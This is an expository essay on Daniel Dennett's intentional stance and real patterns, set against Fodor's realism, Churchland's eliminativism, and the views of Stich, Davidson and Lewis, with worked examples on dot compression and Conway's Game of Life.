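# The Intentional Stance and Real Patterns: Whether Beliefs and Desires Are Real

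## Beliefs, desires and the claim that there are none

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) developed the ideas of the intentional stance and real patterns to explain what it takes to have beliefs and desires. In his view, a creature has them if people can predict its behaviour reliably and compactly by treating it as something that believes and wants, whether or not the parts of its brain match those beliefs and desires one for one. This is the best-known version of interpretivism, the view that the best interpretation of a person's behaviour and dispositions determines what she believes and wants. In a long dispute over beliefs, interpretivists take a middle position between philosophers who hold that every belief is a distinct state inside the head and those who hold that there are no beliefs. The second group thinks that explaining people by what they believe and want is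 the same kind of mistake as explaining illness by an excess of phlegm.

### Propositional attitudes and folk psychology

A woman sees dark clouds and takes an umbrella. We would ordinarily explain this by saying that she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. Neither the belief nor the desire explains her action on its own. A gardener who also expects rain, but wants to stand in it after a month of drought, leaves his umbrella at home.

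Philosophers call states such as beliefs and desires propositional attitudes, a term that comes from Bertrand Russell. The proposition is the content, which can follow the word "that", and the attitude is how the person relates to it. Either can change without the other. For example, someone who believes that it will rain could instead fear or hope that it will, or could believe that the bus is late. Folk psychology is the philosophers' name for the everyday practice of using these attitudes to explain and predict what people think and do. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at a party this evening. Anyone who knows this can infer that Jay now believes she will be there, and will expect him to stay away.

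Nobody needs to state the principles behind such inferences in order to use them, but it is possible to write some of them down. Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, gave several, with *x* standing for a person and *p* and *q* for propositions. In slightly simplified form:

- If *x* fears that *p*, then *x* desires that not-*p*.
- If *x* believes that *p*, and also believes that if *p* then *q*, then *x* believes that *q*, barring confusion or distraction.
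- If *x* desires that *p*, believes that if *q* then *p*, and is able to bring *q* about, then *x* brings *q* about, barring conflicting desires or a strategy she likes better.

If *p* is "I stay dry" and *q* is "I carry an umbrella", the last principle yields the woman's behaviour. Churchland compares the slot for *p* to the slot for a number in "has a mass of *n* kilograms". The principles of folk psychology rely on relations between propositions, such as one following from another, just as physical laws rely on relations between numbers, such as one being the product of two others.

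People predict much of each other's behavior by attributing beliefs and desires. Dennett argues in *Real Patterns* (1991) that without such prediction people could have no joint projects or relationships, and human activity would look like the random jiggling of particles. If someone throws a brick at a woman, anyone who assumes that she sees it and would rather not be hit can easily predict that she will duck. Predicting the same movement by tracing photons to her eye and neurotransmitters from the optic nerve to the motor nerves is hopeless. R. A. Sharpe objected that prediction matters little to our interest in people, and cited Proust's characters. Dennett agrees that people are interesting for their unpredictability, but thinks that it interests us only against a background of routine predictability.

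Churchland thinks folk psychology is probably false, but he does not dispute that it is useful. In a 1979 book he called it a marvellous intellectual achievement. The disagreement is therefore about why it works and what its success shows about the people we apply it to.

### Fodor's realism

Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) gave the most straightforward explanation of why folk psychology works, which is that it is largely true of what goes on inside us. On his view, inner-representation realism, the woman's belief that it will rain is a particular state in her head that has the content *it will rain* and helps cause her to reach for the umbrella. He thought such states were formulae in an inner code, the "language of thought" or Mentalese. These formulae would have meanings, but the brain would process them by their form, as a computer does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's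 *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, Fodor aimed to vindicate the core of folk psychology within physicalism, the doctrine that everything is physical.

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor set out what would have to be true for him to be right about beliefs and desires. A respectable science that posits states with three properties would have to exist, or at least be possible. First, the states are semantically evaluable, which means that a belief can be true or false and a desire can be satisfied or frustrated. Second, they have causal powers. Third, the generalisations that people implicitly rely on when they talk of beliefs and desires are largely true of them. *Staving Off Catastrophe* (Jones, Mulaire and Stich, 1991) reviews the book at length.

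Jones and colleagues consider an objection to the demand that a science recognise beliefs: no science has a category for Picasso prints or legally binding sales, yet nobody concludes that there are none. They reply on Fodor's behalf that the reason for believing in beliefs is that they explain behaviour causally, and if no science recognises them, those causal explanations are false. People could keep using the words, as they still call a calm man phlegmatic without thinking that phlegm makes him calm, but they would have given up the interesting claim, that beliefs cause behaviour. Much of the dispute is about whether a belief is more like phlegm or more like a binding sale, and this reply settles that question only for someone who already thinks that belief explanations describe inner causes.

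Fodor's conditions are also in tension with one another. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where everyone on Earth has an atom-for-atom duplicate, but where the liquid in the rivers is a different compound, XYZ, that looks like water. When an earthling and her twin each think "water is wet", her thought is about H₂O and her twin's is about XYZ, so by ordinary standards they believe different things, even though their brains are the same. Fodor thinks a science of the mind must sort states by their causal powers, which would group together two thoughts that common sense separates. He accepts this, and proposes that scientists work with "narrow content", roughly what remains of a thought's content when the thinker's surroundings are set aside. Jones and colleagues suspect that states sorted this way no longer meet his own conditions, since it is the ordinary, surroundings-dependent content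 that is true or false. So even the version of inner realism closest to common sense would leave science with something a little different from what people ordinarily mean by beliefs.

Fodor wrote that a collapse of belief-desire psychology would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species".

### Churchland's case for elimination

Churchland thinks that folk psychology, our common-sense conception of the mind, may well collapse, and he is rather cheerful about it. He defines eliminative materialism, or eliminativism, as the thesis that this conception is a radically false theory, which a completed neuroscience will displace. Displacement differs from reduction, as when physicists reduced the temperature of a gas to the average energy of its molecules and still held that temperature was real. Churchland expects beliefs to be rejected entirely, as chemists rejected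 phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly released. He treats folk psychology as an empirical theory, which some of his opponents deny it is, and gives three reasons to doubt that it is true.

Churchland begins with what folk psychology leaves unexplained: mental illness, creative imagination, differences in intelligence, sleep, memory, perceptual illusions and the ability to catch a fly ball on the run. He gives most emphasis to learning. If learning consists in storing and manipulating propositional attitudes, then nobody can explain in those terms how an infant learns to store and manipulate them. Although Churchland admits that such gaps do not yet show that folk psychology is false, he thinks they show that it is superficial. That seems fair, but a theory that cannot explain sleep may still be right that someone took an umbrella because she believed it would rain.

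Churchland also argues from the history of folk psychology. People once explained the wind by its anger and the river by its generosity, and only in the last two or three thousand years have they confined such explanations to humans and the higher animals. He says we are still hardly better than Sophocles at explaining human behaviour in these terms, and twenty-five centuries is a long time for a theory to make no progress on so many unsolved problems. But a theory that already did its job would also stay the same for a long time. Churchland answers that folk psychology plainly does not do its job, and his evidence is the list of things it fails to explain, so the lack of progress adds less to his case than it appears to.

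Churchland gives most weight to how poorly beliefs and desires fit with the rest of science. Particle physics, chemistry, evolutionary theory, physiology and neuroscience now combine into one account of what a human being is, and parts of it already explain sensation and the control of movement. Beliefs and desires have no place in that account, and he sees no prospect of their getting one. He compares their position to how alchemy must have looked when chemists were working out the elements.

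Paul Churchland's conclusion is more guarded than his reputation suggests. He calls folk psychology "a serious candidate for outright elimination" and says that we can insist on nothing stronger at this stage.

A popular objection is that eliminativism refutes itself, because anyone who asserts that there are no beliefs must believe what she is saying, or her words are just noise. Paul Churchland replies that this assumes words have meaning only because beliefs lie behind them, which is part of what he questions. In a parallel he borrows from Patricia Churchland, a seventeenth-century vitalist could have "refuted" anyone who denied the existence of vital spirit by pointing out that a person without vital spirit would be dead, and so unable to deny anything. I think most readers will grant that this answers the charge of incoherence, though it doesn't make eliminativism any more likely to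 be true.

Churchland has more trouble with another defence of belief talk, on which a belief is an abstract condition. A person is in that condition because of how her states and behaviour are related to one another, so no particular piece of brain has to correspond to it. Churchland imagines an alchemist who defends alchemy in the same way. The alchemist says that to be "ensouled by mercury" is simply to be shiny, to liquefy under heat and to combine with certain other substances, and that the details of the atoms don't matter. Such a defence could protect almost any bad theory, so anyone who thinks beliefs can exist without matching parts in the brain, including Dennett, needs to explain what belief talk has that alchemy lacked.

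### Five positions

Dennett complains that philosophers treat the matter as a choice between two answers, on which beliefs either join the viruses among real things or join the banshees. In 1991 he set out five positions instead, from the most realist to the least:

- Fodor's "industrial-strength" realism, on which beliefs are real only if the pattern that people dimly make out in behaviour also exists, more cleanly, among structures in the brain.
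- The "regular strength" realism of Donald Davidson, who compares rival but equally good interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, two ways of recording the same facts.
- Dennett's own mild realism, on which beliefs are as real as the predictive patterns that belief talk describes, and two such patterns may fit one person equally well and still disagree about her.
- The "milder-than-mild irrealism" that he ascribes to Richard Rorty, on which the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders.
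- Churchland's eliminative materialism, which denies that there are beliefs and comes with a forecast that neuroscientists will find a better pattern for prediction.

The ranking is Dennett's own, and it is no accident that it puts him in the middle. He says that all five camps accept folk psychology as a highly reliable way to predict people, but a few pages later he suggests that Rorty might attribute its success to the players encouraging one another, so the agreement is firmest among the other four. Dennett thinks Fodor's and Churchland's views are both possible, but objects that each goes well beyond the evidence.

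### Where the doubters went

In *Unreal Beliefs*, their introduction to a special journal issue on a book by the philosopher Krzysztof Poslajko, Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski (2025) report that hardly anyone now defends eliminativism in its radical form. They say this is mainly because the concepts of folk psychology seem indispensable, both in everyday life and in the sciences of the mind. This is the two editors' judgement, not the result of a survey, but it fits William Lycan's account of the 1980s, when the doctrine was at its strongest. He notes that even its advocates then endorsed it as a plausible conjecture or a good bet, and that no one accepted it without qualification.

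Most philosophers who remain sceptical about beliefs now hold one of two milder views. One is mental fictionalism, which says that there are, strictly speaking, no beliefs, but that ascribing them is a useful fiction that, in Poslajko's phrasing, helps people to navigate social life. This view also faces a version of the self-refutation problem, because distinguishing a fiction from a factual claim seems to require taking different attitudes to the two.

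Superficialists accept that people have beliefs but deny that belief is a deep component of how the mind works. On this kind of view, the statement that the woman believes it will rain truly describes how she tends to act, think and feel, and does not imply that a sentence is stored in her head. Poslajko's view that beliefs exist but are not real is a variant of superficialism. Nearly everyone now allows that people may go on ascribing beliefs, so the dispute has shifted to what makes an ascription true.

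### What people want

Whether desires are real matters outside the philosophy of mind because many moral and political commitments concern what people want. Doctors ask for consent before they operate, executors carry out the wishes of the dead, and some economists measure welfare by how far people's preferences are satisfied. All of these practices seem to require that people want things, since a doctor cannot respect a patient's wish to refuse surgery if no one has ever had a desire.

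Churchland denies that eliminativism would end normative concerns, and expects a mature neuroscience to supply better terms for them. But he is discussing standards of good thinking, which someone could conceivably restate without mentioning belief. A duty to respect what the patient wants seems harder to restate without mentioning wanting. If the science of the mind turns out as Fodor expects, his realism would be right and the desires this duty concerns would be real.

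## The intentional stance: predicting a system by treating it as rational

Dennett begins his explanation of why folk psychology works with what people do when they use it. They treat the other person as rational, work out what she ought to believe and want, and expect her to act on it. Dennett calls this adopting the intentional stance. "Intentional" here refers to intentionality, not to doing something on purpose. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, define intentionality as aboutness, which a belief about icebergs has and an iceberg lacks.

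### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, introduced the stance through someone who is playing chess against a computer and wants to guess its next move.

The player could try to predict the computer's reply from the physical stance. He would start with the machine's actual state and use the laws of nature to trace the energy from the keys he presses through the circuits until the machine types its reply. Dennett thinks this would work in principle, but there are far too many variables for anyone to do it. The physical stance is more useful when something has gone wrong. It is the only stance from which the player can predict that the computer will not answer because there is flood water in it.

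If he knows the program, he can use the design stance instead. He ignores what the machine is made of, assumes that every part works as designed, and follows the program's instructions until they produce a move. He can choose the level of detail, treating the smallest parts as transistors, as multipliers and dividers, or as components that generate strategies and test their consequences. People use the same stance when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Dennett also applies it to kidneys and hearts, which have functions but no human designer. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (2020) separates an "intentional designer" stance from a "teleological" one, and concludes that the design stance is then no longer a middle step between the physical and intentional stances.

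By 1971, according to Dennett, the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. A human opponent's best hope was to ask which move would be most rational, given the goals of chess, its rules and the information the computer had. That information might include the opponent's weakness for exchanging knights and bishops, as well as the position on the board. This is the intentional stance. A player who takes it assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is good, so a flaw in the program can make the prediction wrong even when nothing has broken.

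Predictions from the intentional stance are often inexact. A typical chess position allows many legal moves, and the stance narrows them to perhaps half a dozen that have some merit. Dennett (1981) makes the same point about people in *True Believers*. Nobody can foresee the exact words of a politician's speech, but an observer may be very confident that the politician will side with the unions against his party.

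The same person can take the intentional stance toward a computer to play against it, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it. In 1971 Dennett said that the player would reach the same prediction whether he spoke of the computer's beliefs, its "belief-analogues" or its "Intentional whatnots", and he did not claim that the computer really had beliefs.

### How to attribute beliefs and desires

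In *True Believers* Dennett sets out the strategy in four steps:

1. Decide to treat the object as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

Suppose a mouse can see a cat waiting at a hole on the left and cheese at a hole on the right. It ought to believe that the cat is on the left and the cheese is on the right, and it ought to want to eat and to stay alive. So we can predict that it will go right without knowing anything about mazes or how mice learn.

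Dennett's main rule for attributing beliefs is to assume that the subject believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. If someone watched a gun being loaded and later says she didn't know it was loaded, people won't believe her. But she may spend an hour in a room without learning the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, because she has no interest in it. The rule attributes slightly too many beliefs, since people forget even important things, but Dennett guesses that it covers more than nine-tenths of what anyone believes.

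Dennett thinks false beliefs need a special explanation. On his view, any false belief grows out of true ones, with the error entering at some point through an illusion, a failing memory or a fraud. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool is right that he is in a bar, that the stool is less than a yard away and that he seems to see a snake. Even if Democritus's physics was entirely false, he had countless true beliefs about things like which house he lived in and what to look for in a pair of sandals.

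To attribute desires, the interpreter starts from a familiar list: survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. If someone says she moved her chair to be more comfortable, nobody asks why she wants comfort. The interpreter then adds whatever the person believes is good for her or is the best means to her other ends. A bizarre or harmful desire needs a special explanation, just as a false belief does. Desires can become much more specific once people can put them into words, as when someone orders a two-egg mushroom omelette.

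These rules seem circular. A man's standing under a tree is evidence that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry. It is also evidence that he wants to stay dry, but only if he believes the tree will shelter him. Asking him settles the matter only if he wants to tell the truth. The American philosopher W. V. Quine distrusted talk of belief partly for this reason. Dennett replies that we can escape the circle because people generally have the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their circumstances. This is the rationality assumption. Without this assumption, attributing beliefs to the mouse would not help us predict anything, because the mouse might believe that there was a cat on the left and that it had better avoid cats, and still go left.

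In 1971 Dennett justified the assumption of rationality by appealing to evolution. If we landed on a planet and found things that moved and multiplied but were quite unlike us, and we had reason to think that natural selection had shaped them, we could work out what they needed, what information would help them get it and what they would probably do.

### From a useful strategy to real beliefs

Ten years later Dennett made the much stronger claim that to be a believer is simply to be an intentional system, meaning anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively from the intentional stance. On this view, to believe that there is milk in the fridge is to be an intentional system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief.

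Dennett contrasts the intentional strategy with astrology. An astrologer applies rules to the date and hour of a person's birth to predict events in her life. If this worked on some people, we could call them "astrological systems", and we would want to know why it worked. As far as anyone knows there are none, and astrologers succeed only by luck or by being so vague that almost any outcome would confirm what they said. The intentional strategy could have failed in the same way, but Dennett would bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. People can choose whether to use the strategy, but how well it works does not depend on their choice. This is why he thinks belief is objective, even though nobody can detect it without interpretation.

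This also gives him a partial answer to Churchland's alchemist. The phrase "ensouled by mercury" sums up a handful of properties, whereas someone who attributes beliefs to a stranger can predict many actions she has never seen. The answer is only partial because chemists eventually predicted everything the alchemists could and far more, and Churchland expects neuroscientists to surpass belief attribution in the same way.

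### Thermostats, clams and lightning

This definition is broad enough to count some unlikely things as believers. Dennett says that the strategy works on clams and thermostats. We can predict that a clam will keep its shell shut until it is convinced that the danger has passed, and that a thermostat will turn off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough. An electrician once explained to Dennett that lightning always wants the best route to ground but sometimes takes the second best, and used this principle to protect Dennett's water pump.

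Dennett does not try to separate the real believers in this list from the things that people merely treat as believers, because he expects any line between them to be arbitrary. But he does exclude a lectern. Someone could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and could correctly predict that it will not move. The prediction is worthless because we already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance lets us make predictions that we often have no other practical way of making.

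That test seems to make a thermostat a believer for some observers and not for others, since an engineer can understand it without attributing beliefs to it. Robert Nozick raised the same worry about people by imagining Martians so good at physics that they could predict us without attributing beliefs to us. Dennett finds it intolerable that whether something is a believer should depend on how clever the observer is.

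Dennett therefore accepts the thermostat as a minimal case and explains why it differs so much from a person. Its "beliefs" are hardly about temperature at all, because the same mechanism could just as well regulate the depth of water in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose we give it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it they are cold, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. Suppose it also chooses the fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition leaves fewer other uses for the device, and so gives us more reason to say that its states are about heat and about this room. A person is connected to her surroundings in so many ways that almost no others could replace them. Dennett thinks the difference is one of degree, though an enormous one, and that there is "no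 magic moment" at which real belief begins.

Jonathan Bennett, who generally sides with Dennett, thinks there is a better reason to leave thermostats out. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he asks why we should ever explain behaviour by beliefs when chemical explanations are deeper and more precise. He answers that talk of beliefs can unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. An animal looking for food may run, swim, climb or dig, sometimes because of a smell and sometimes because of a sound. No single chemical explanation covers all of these episodes and only these, but in each one the animal could do something to get food, and did it. Bennett calls this the unity condition, and holds that we are entitled to talk of beliefs and desires only where it is met.

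A sea creature that waves its tentacles toward its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical does not meet the condition, because one link between stimulus and movement accounts for everything it does. The thermostat doesn't meet it either. A clam also fails if a single kind of stimulus explains every closing of its shell. The condition also allows for error. If an animal snaps at a fly-sized piece of bark, but catches flies in other ways and otherwise ignores bark, it was probably after a fly and made a mistake.

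Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, accepts the example of the hungry animal but doubts that the condition marks a boundary. What one theorist sees as a unifying concept, another may see as an inflated name for a list of separate reflexes. He compares a perfect intentional system to a frictionless bearing, which real things only approximate. He also thinks Bennett's considerations already follow from two of his own rules, which are to assume the animal is rational and to attribute no more to it than its behaviour requires.

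The two positions are close, since Bennett agrees that unity comes in degrees and claims only that some things have too little of it to count as having beliefs. But Dennett's second rule seems to favour Bennett. If we should attribute no more than the behaviour requires, we should not attribute beliefs to a thermostat, because a description of one switch fully explains its behaviour. Bennett quotes Dennett as saying that discovering a much too simple mechanism disconfirms an explanation in terms of beliefs. Dennett can accept that thermostats have no beliefs without losing anything he needs to say about people.

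### Are people rational enough?

Irrational people are a more serious difficulty for the intentional stance than thermostats are. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s, Stich (2011) argues that someone who adopted Dennett's notion of belief could no longer describe ordinary mistakes. For example, an astronaut might send his craft into a spin because he got a sum wrong or forgot about an asteroid he could see through the window. A man with a severe allergy to chocolate might want a chocolate bar and eat it. We easily describe such people, but an ideally rational agent would not make the astronaut's mistakes or have the other man's desire. Stich adds that, on this notion of belief, psychologists who study errors in reasoning would have nothing coherent to study.

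Stich finds two replies in Dennett's work, which he calls the hard line and the soft line. On the hard line, belief talk starts to break down when people are irrational. Dennett wrote in 1971 that when a prediction fails, we first look for something the person didn't know or wanted more, and only then question her rationality. If she remains unpredictable, we may give up on beliefs and manage her from the design stance. Stich thinks this misdescribes what people do. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich assumes the boy is not yet good at sums, without wondering whether the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or means to cheat him.

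Stich also does not accept that evolution guarantees rationality. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then avoids all similar food will form many false beliefs about what is poisonous, and may survive because of them.

Dennett defends the hard line with a comparison to chess. Suppose that in some population of poor players, each game contains, on average, three illegal moves that neither player notices. We would say they are playing chess badly, not that they are playing a different game whose rules permit those moves. In the same way, someone who fails to see what follows from her beliefs falls short of a norm that still applies to her. This is convincing, but Dennett adds that to predict what such players will do, we must stop talking about chess moves and talk about their tendencies to push pieces of wood around a board. This seems too strong. A chess teacher can predict that a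 beginner will try to castle out of check, and that prediction describes the mistake in terms of chess moves.

The soft line drops that claim. In *True Believers*, the interpreter starts by assuming perfect rationality and "revises downward as circumstances dictate", though Dennett sets aside the question of how to make these revisions. In another 1981 essay, quoted by Stich, he grants that people learn a good deal from experience about how others go wrong, and insists only that this knowledge rests on a framework of norms. Revising the assumption does not settle every case. When people deceive themselves or seem to believe contradictory things, Dennett holds that there may be no fact about exactly what they believe, just as there is no correct wiring diagram for a partly melted amplifier.

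Stich prefers the soft line, but thinks we measure other people against ourselves rather than an ideal. This explains why we find some errors easier to describe than others. If a safety engineer fails to stop a dangerous operation because nobody has yet proved the theorem that would have revealed the danger, we easily understand his ignorance, though an ideal reasoner would have seen the problem. But if a worker who has memorised the instruction to evacuate when a red light flashes sees the light flash and says that evacuating never occurred to him, we look for a hidden motive, because we cannot imagine making that mistake ourselves.

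Stich seems right about the boy at the lemonade stand, since we predict his mistake from what we know of children, not from what he ought to believe. But Stich's own account still includes a weaker rationality assumption. He agrees that it becomes difficult to attribute beliefs to someone whose reasoning differs too much from ours, and we take ourselves to be roughly rational. He rejects an ideal standard that would apply equally to people, frogs and chess computers, and he doubts that anyone can say what a frog ought to believe about a passing fly.

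### Davidson and Lewis

Davidson arrived at a similar assumption by asking how we understand what other people say. His 1973 essay "Radical Interpretation" concerns an interpreter who must make sense of a speaker without a dictionary or any prior knowledge of what he thinks. She can observe which sentences he holds true and in what circumstances. If he says "Es regnet" whenever it is raining near him, she can take it to mean "It is raining", but only by assuming that he is usually right about the weather. Davidson calls this the principle of charity, and thinks that if we found a creature's beliefs mostly false or inconsistent, we would have no reason to credit it with beliefs. Unlike Dennett, he ties belief to language, so on his view mice and clams have none. He also holds that particular beliefs and desires are physical events that cause actions, although no strict laws connect the mental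 descriptions of those events with the physical ones.

The American philosopher David Lewis published an essay with the same title in 1974. He supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asks how those facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. He answers with constraints that any correct interpretation must satisfy. It should give Karl roughly the beliefs and desires he ought to have, given the life he has led, and these should make sense of what he does. Lewis lets our own opinions guide what Karl ought to believe, including what we would have believed in his place, so his standard is closer to Stich's than to Dennett's. Unlike Dennett, he thinks that beliefs are inner states that cause behaviour, and he does not make predictive success the test of whether someone has them. He is also less willing to accept that two interpretations could be equally good.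 If the known constraints allowed two perfect but conflicting interpretations of Karl, Lewis would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints.

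## Real patterns: when a regularity counts as real

If a person's beliefs are a pattern in her behaviour that only an interpreter can pick out, the pattern might be in the behaviour or only in the interpreter's mind. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett approaches this problem by first looking at printed dots instead of people. He claims only that his view of beliefs may well be right, because a parallel view is demonstrably right about simpler cases.

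### Nine hundred dots

Dennett's program printed ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so the rows together form five black bars. Dennett calls this pattern "bar code". He had the program add varying amounts of random noise to produce six versions, or "frames", labelled A to F. Frame D is almost perfect bar code. Frames A and C each have 25 per cent noise, though in different places. Frame F looks like pure noise, and readers have to take Dennett's word that it came from the same program.

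Dennett resists saying that frame F contains bar code, though anyone who knows where the six frames came from may want to say that they all do. A pattern that nobody could discern even in principle seems to him a contradiction, like a silent symphony. He makes "discernible in principle" exact with a definition from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. A series is random if the shortest program that specifies it to a computer has about as many bits as the series itself. If some shorter description reproduces the series, it has a pattern.

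The simplest way to send someone a frame is to send one binary digit, or bit, for each dot. This "bit map" takes 900 bits and works for any frame. Frame D can be sent in fewer bits by describing the bars and then listing the dots that break the pattern. Identifying one of the 900 dots takes about ten bits, since ten binary digits can number 1,024 things. Listing nine wrong dots therefore takes about 90 bits, but listing 90, or 10 per cent of the frame, takes about 900, as many as the bit map.

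This is a problem for frame A. If 25 per cent noise means that one dot in four has the wrong colour, the list has 225 entries and takes 2,250 bits, two and a half times as many as the bit map. Yet anyone can see the bars. Dennett writes as though the lists grow from frame to frame until F's is trivially longer than the bit map. This is true of a better code, but not of a list of ten-bit addresses.

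A better code goes through the dots in order and records only whether each one matches bar code, with the shortest signals for the commonest results. Take the dots in pairs. With 25 per cent noise, both dots in a pair match nine times in sixteen, so that result gets a single digit, 0. The code uses 10 when only the second dot is wrong, 110 when only the first is wrong and 111 when both are. A pair then takes about 1.69 bits on average, and the frame about 760. Longer groups do slightly better, down to a limit that comes from Claude Shannon's theory of information. If *p* is the share of wrong dots, the limit in bits per dot is

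H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

When *p* is 0.25, this is about 0.81, which gives 730 bits for the frame. The table leaves out the small number of bits needed to describe the bars themselves.

| Wrong dots | Listing each one | Most efficient code | Bit map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (9 dots) | 90 bits | 73 bits | 900 bits |
| 10% (90 dots) | 900 bits | 422 bits | 900 bits |
| 25% (225 dots) | 2,250 bits | 730 bits | 900 bits |
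| 50% (450 dots) | 4,500 bits | 900 bits | 900 bits |

When half the dots are wrong, knowing about the bars doesn't help describe the frame, and describing the bars adds a few bits to the total length. Dennett says this of frame F, so his conclusion holds even though his list of exceptions does not support it.

Sending just the name "F" doesn't count as a shorter description, because a general system needs a different name for each of the 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, and on average those names would be no shorter than the bit map.

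Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". People can therefore miss patterns that are there. If we rewrote frame B in hexadecimal digits, it would look random to us, though the data would be the same. Expert chess players can glance at a position from a real game and recall it accurately, but they do much worse when the same pieces are scattered at random. Novices find both boards equally hard. People can also see patterns that are not there, as when they find meaning in a random series.

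Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, points out that no program can calculate the length of the shortest description for every series. So producing a shorter description shows that a series has a pattern, but no general method can show that it has none. Other philosophers have tightened the criterion since 1991. *Really Real Patterns* (2022), for instance, requires that a short program be able to interpret the physical system as having the pattern.

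### Gliders, eaters and a chess player

Dennett's dots on a page are static, so he turns next to a system that changes over time, the mathematician John Horton Conway's Game of Life. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. Time advances in ticks, and each cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next tick. With any other number, it is off.

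Three "on" cells in a horizontal line become a vertical line at the next tick. The middle cell has two neighbours on, so it stays on. The end cells have one each, so they go off. The cells just above and below the middle have three each, so they come on. At the following tick, the line becomes horizontal again.

Other arrangements travel, such as the glider, a group of five cells whose shape reappears every four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. An eater is a group that can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. Anyone who applies the rule to every cell can predict the grid's future perfectly, which in Dennett's terms is the physical stance with no noise. Someone who talks about gliders instead has to add "usually" or "provided nothing gets in the way", because stray debris can break one. But without applying the rule 400 times, she can predict that an undisturbed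 glider will be 100 cells further along its diagonal after 400 ticks.

Such parts can in principle form a universal computer, with streams of gliders as its tape. William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing version would need about ten trillion cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across, and from far enough away to see it all, the pattern would look like a hazy glow. A universal computer can run any program, so this one could play chess against itself.

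An observer who guesses that the haze is a computer can stop tracking gliders and follow its symbols and machine states instead. If she realizes that it is playing chess, she can take the intentional stance, working out White's best move and translating it into the stream of gliders that should appear next. She then doesn't have to calculate the states of trillions of cells over a few hundred thousand ticks. Her predictions will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or debris may wreck the machine before the game ends.

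In the Game of Life, individual cells turn on or off but never move. Dennett asks whether gliders really move or whether only patterns of cells do, and whether someone who prefers to speak of patterns should at least accept that the moving patterns are real. There seems to be no good reason to deny it. Although nothing in the Game of Life is hidden and one rule determines everything that happens, an observer who knows that a pattern implements a chess game can make predictions in her head that would otherwise be far beyond her.

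### Jones and Brown

Two people may find different patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones sees bar code in a noisy frame such as E and bets on the next dot, accepting odds that allow for fairly frequent errors. Brown sees a more complicated pattern that captures some order in the dots Jones treats as noise, and he is wrong only about 5 per cent of the time. He tells Jones that bar code is a mere appearance and that his own pattern is more real. Jones replies that if his pattern were an illusion, he would have gone broke betting on it.

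If Jones is right three times in four and both men bet a pound at a time at even odds, Jones gains 50p per bet on average and Brown gains 90p. But if Brown's calculations take twice as long, Jones makes a pound in the time Brown takes to make 90p.

Dennett thinks this trade-off between simplicity and accuracy is everywhere in nature. In an example he takes from William Wimsatt, a bird that eats insects tracks them one by one, while an anteater averages over an ant-filled area. Engineers mostly use Newton's mechanics, though Einstein's is more accurate. People using folk psychology also accept some errors in return for quick and easy predictions.

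So far Jones and Brown need not disagree. Brown's pattern includes the bars Jones sees and also explains some of what Jones treats as noise, and Jones could accept that addition.

### Ella

Dennett then has Jones and Brown interpret a person, Ella. Both interpretations are compact and reliable, and they broadly agree about her beliefs and desires, but they simplify her in different ways and sometimes lead to different bets. In Dennett's most dramatic case, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't.

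Over the years each man builds up a record. When both are right, both interpretations look good, and when both are wrong, both men attribute the error to noise. When they disagree, sometimes Brown wins and sometimes Jones does. If either could find a pattern in these wins and losses, he could use it to improve his interpretation. Dennett claims that there may be no such pattern, in which case no single win shows that one interpretation is closer to the truth.

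Dennett holds that this is so even if Ella does kill herself. Jones will treat his failure to predict it as noise, and Dennett thinks this is no more of an excuse than Brown's doing the same after wrongly expecting her to order the lobster. An interpretation can still be plainly wrong. If someone has to claim that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates in foil and so did not believe the gun was loaded, and then has to invent a reason for that mistake too, we can reject his interpretation.

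Dennett grants that for at least a few hundred milliseconds before Ella's death, the evidence would swing sharply towards Brown. But this would not settle the matter, because to find that evidence earlier, the men would have had to drop to the design or physical stance and study details that both had agreed to ignore.

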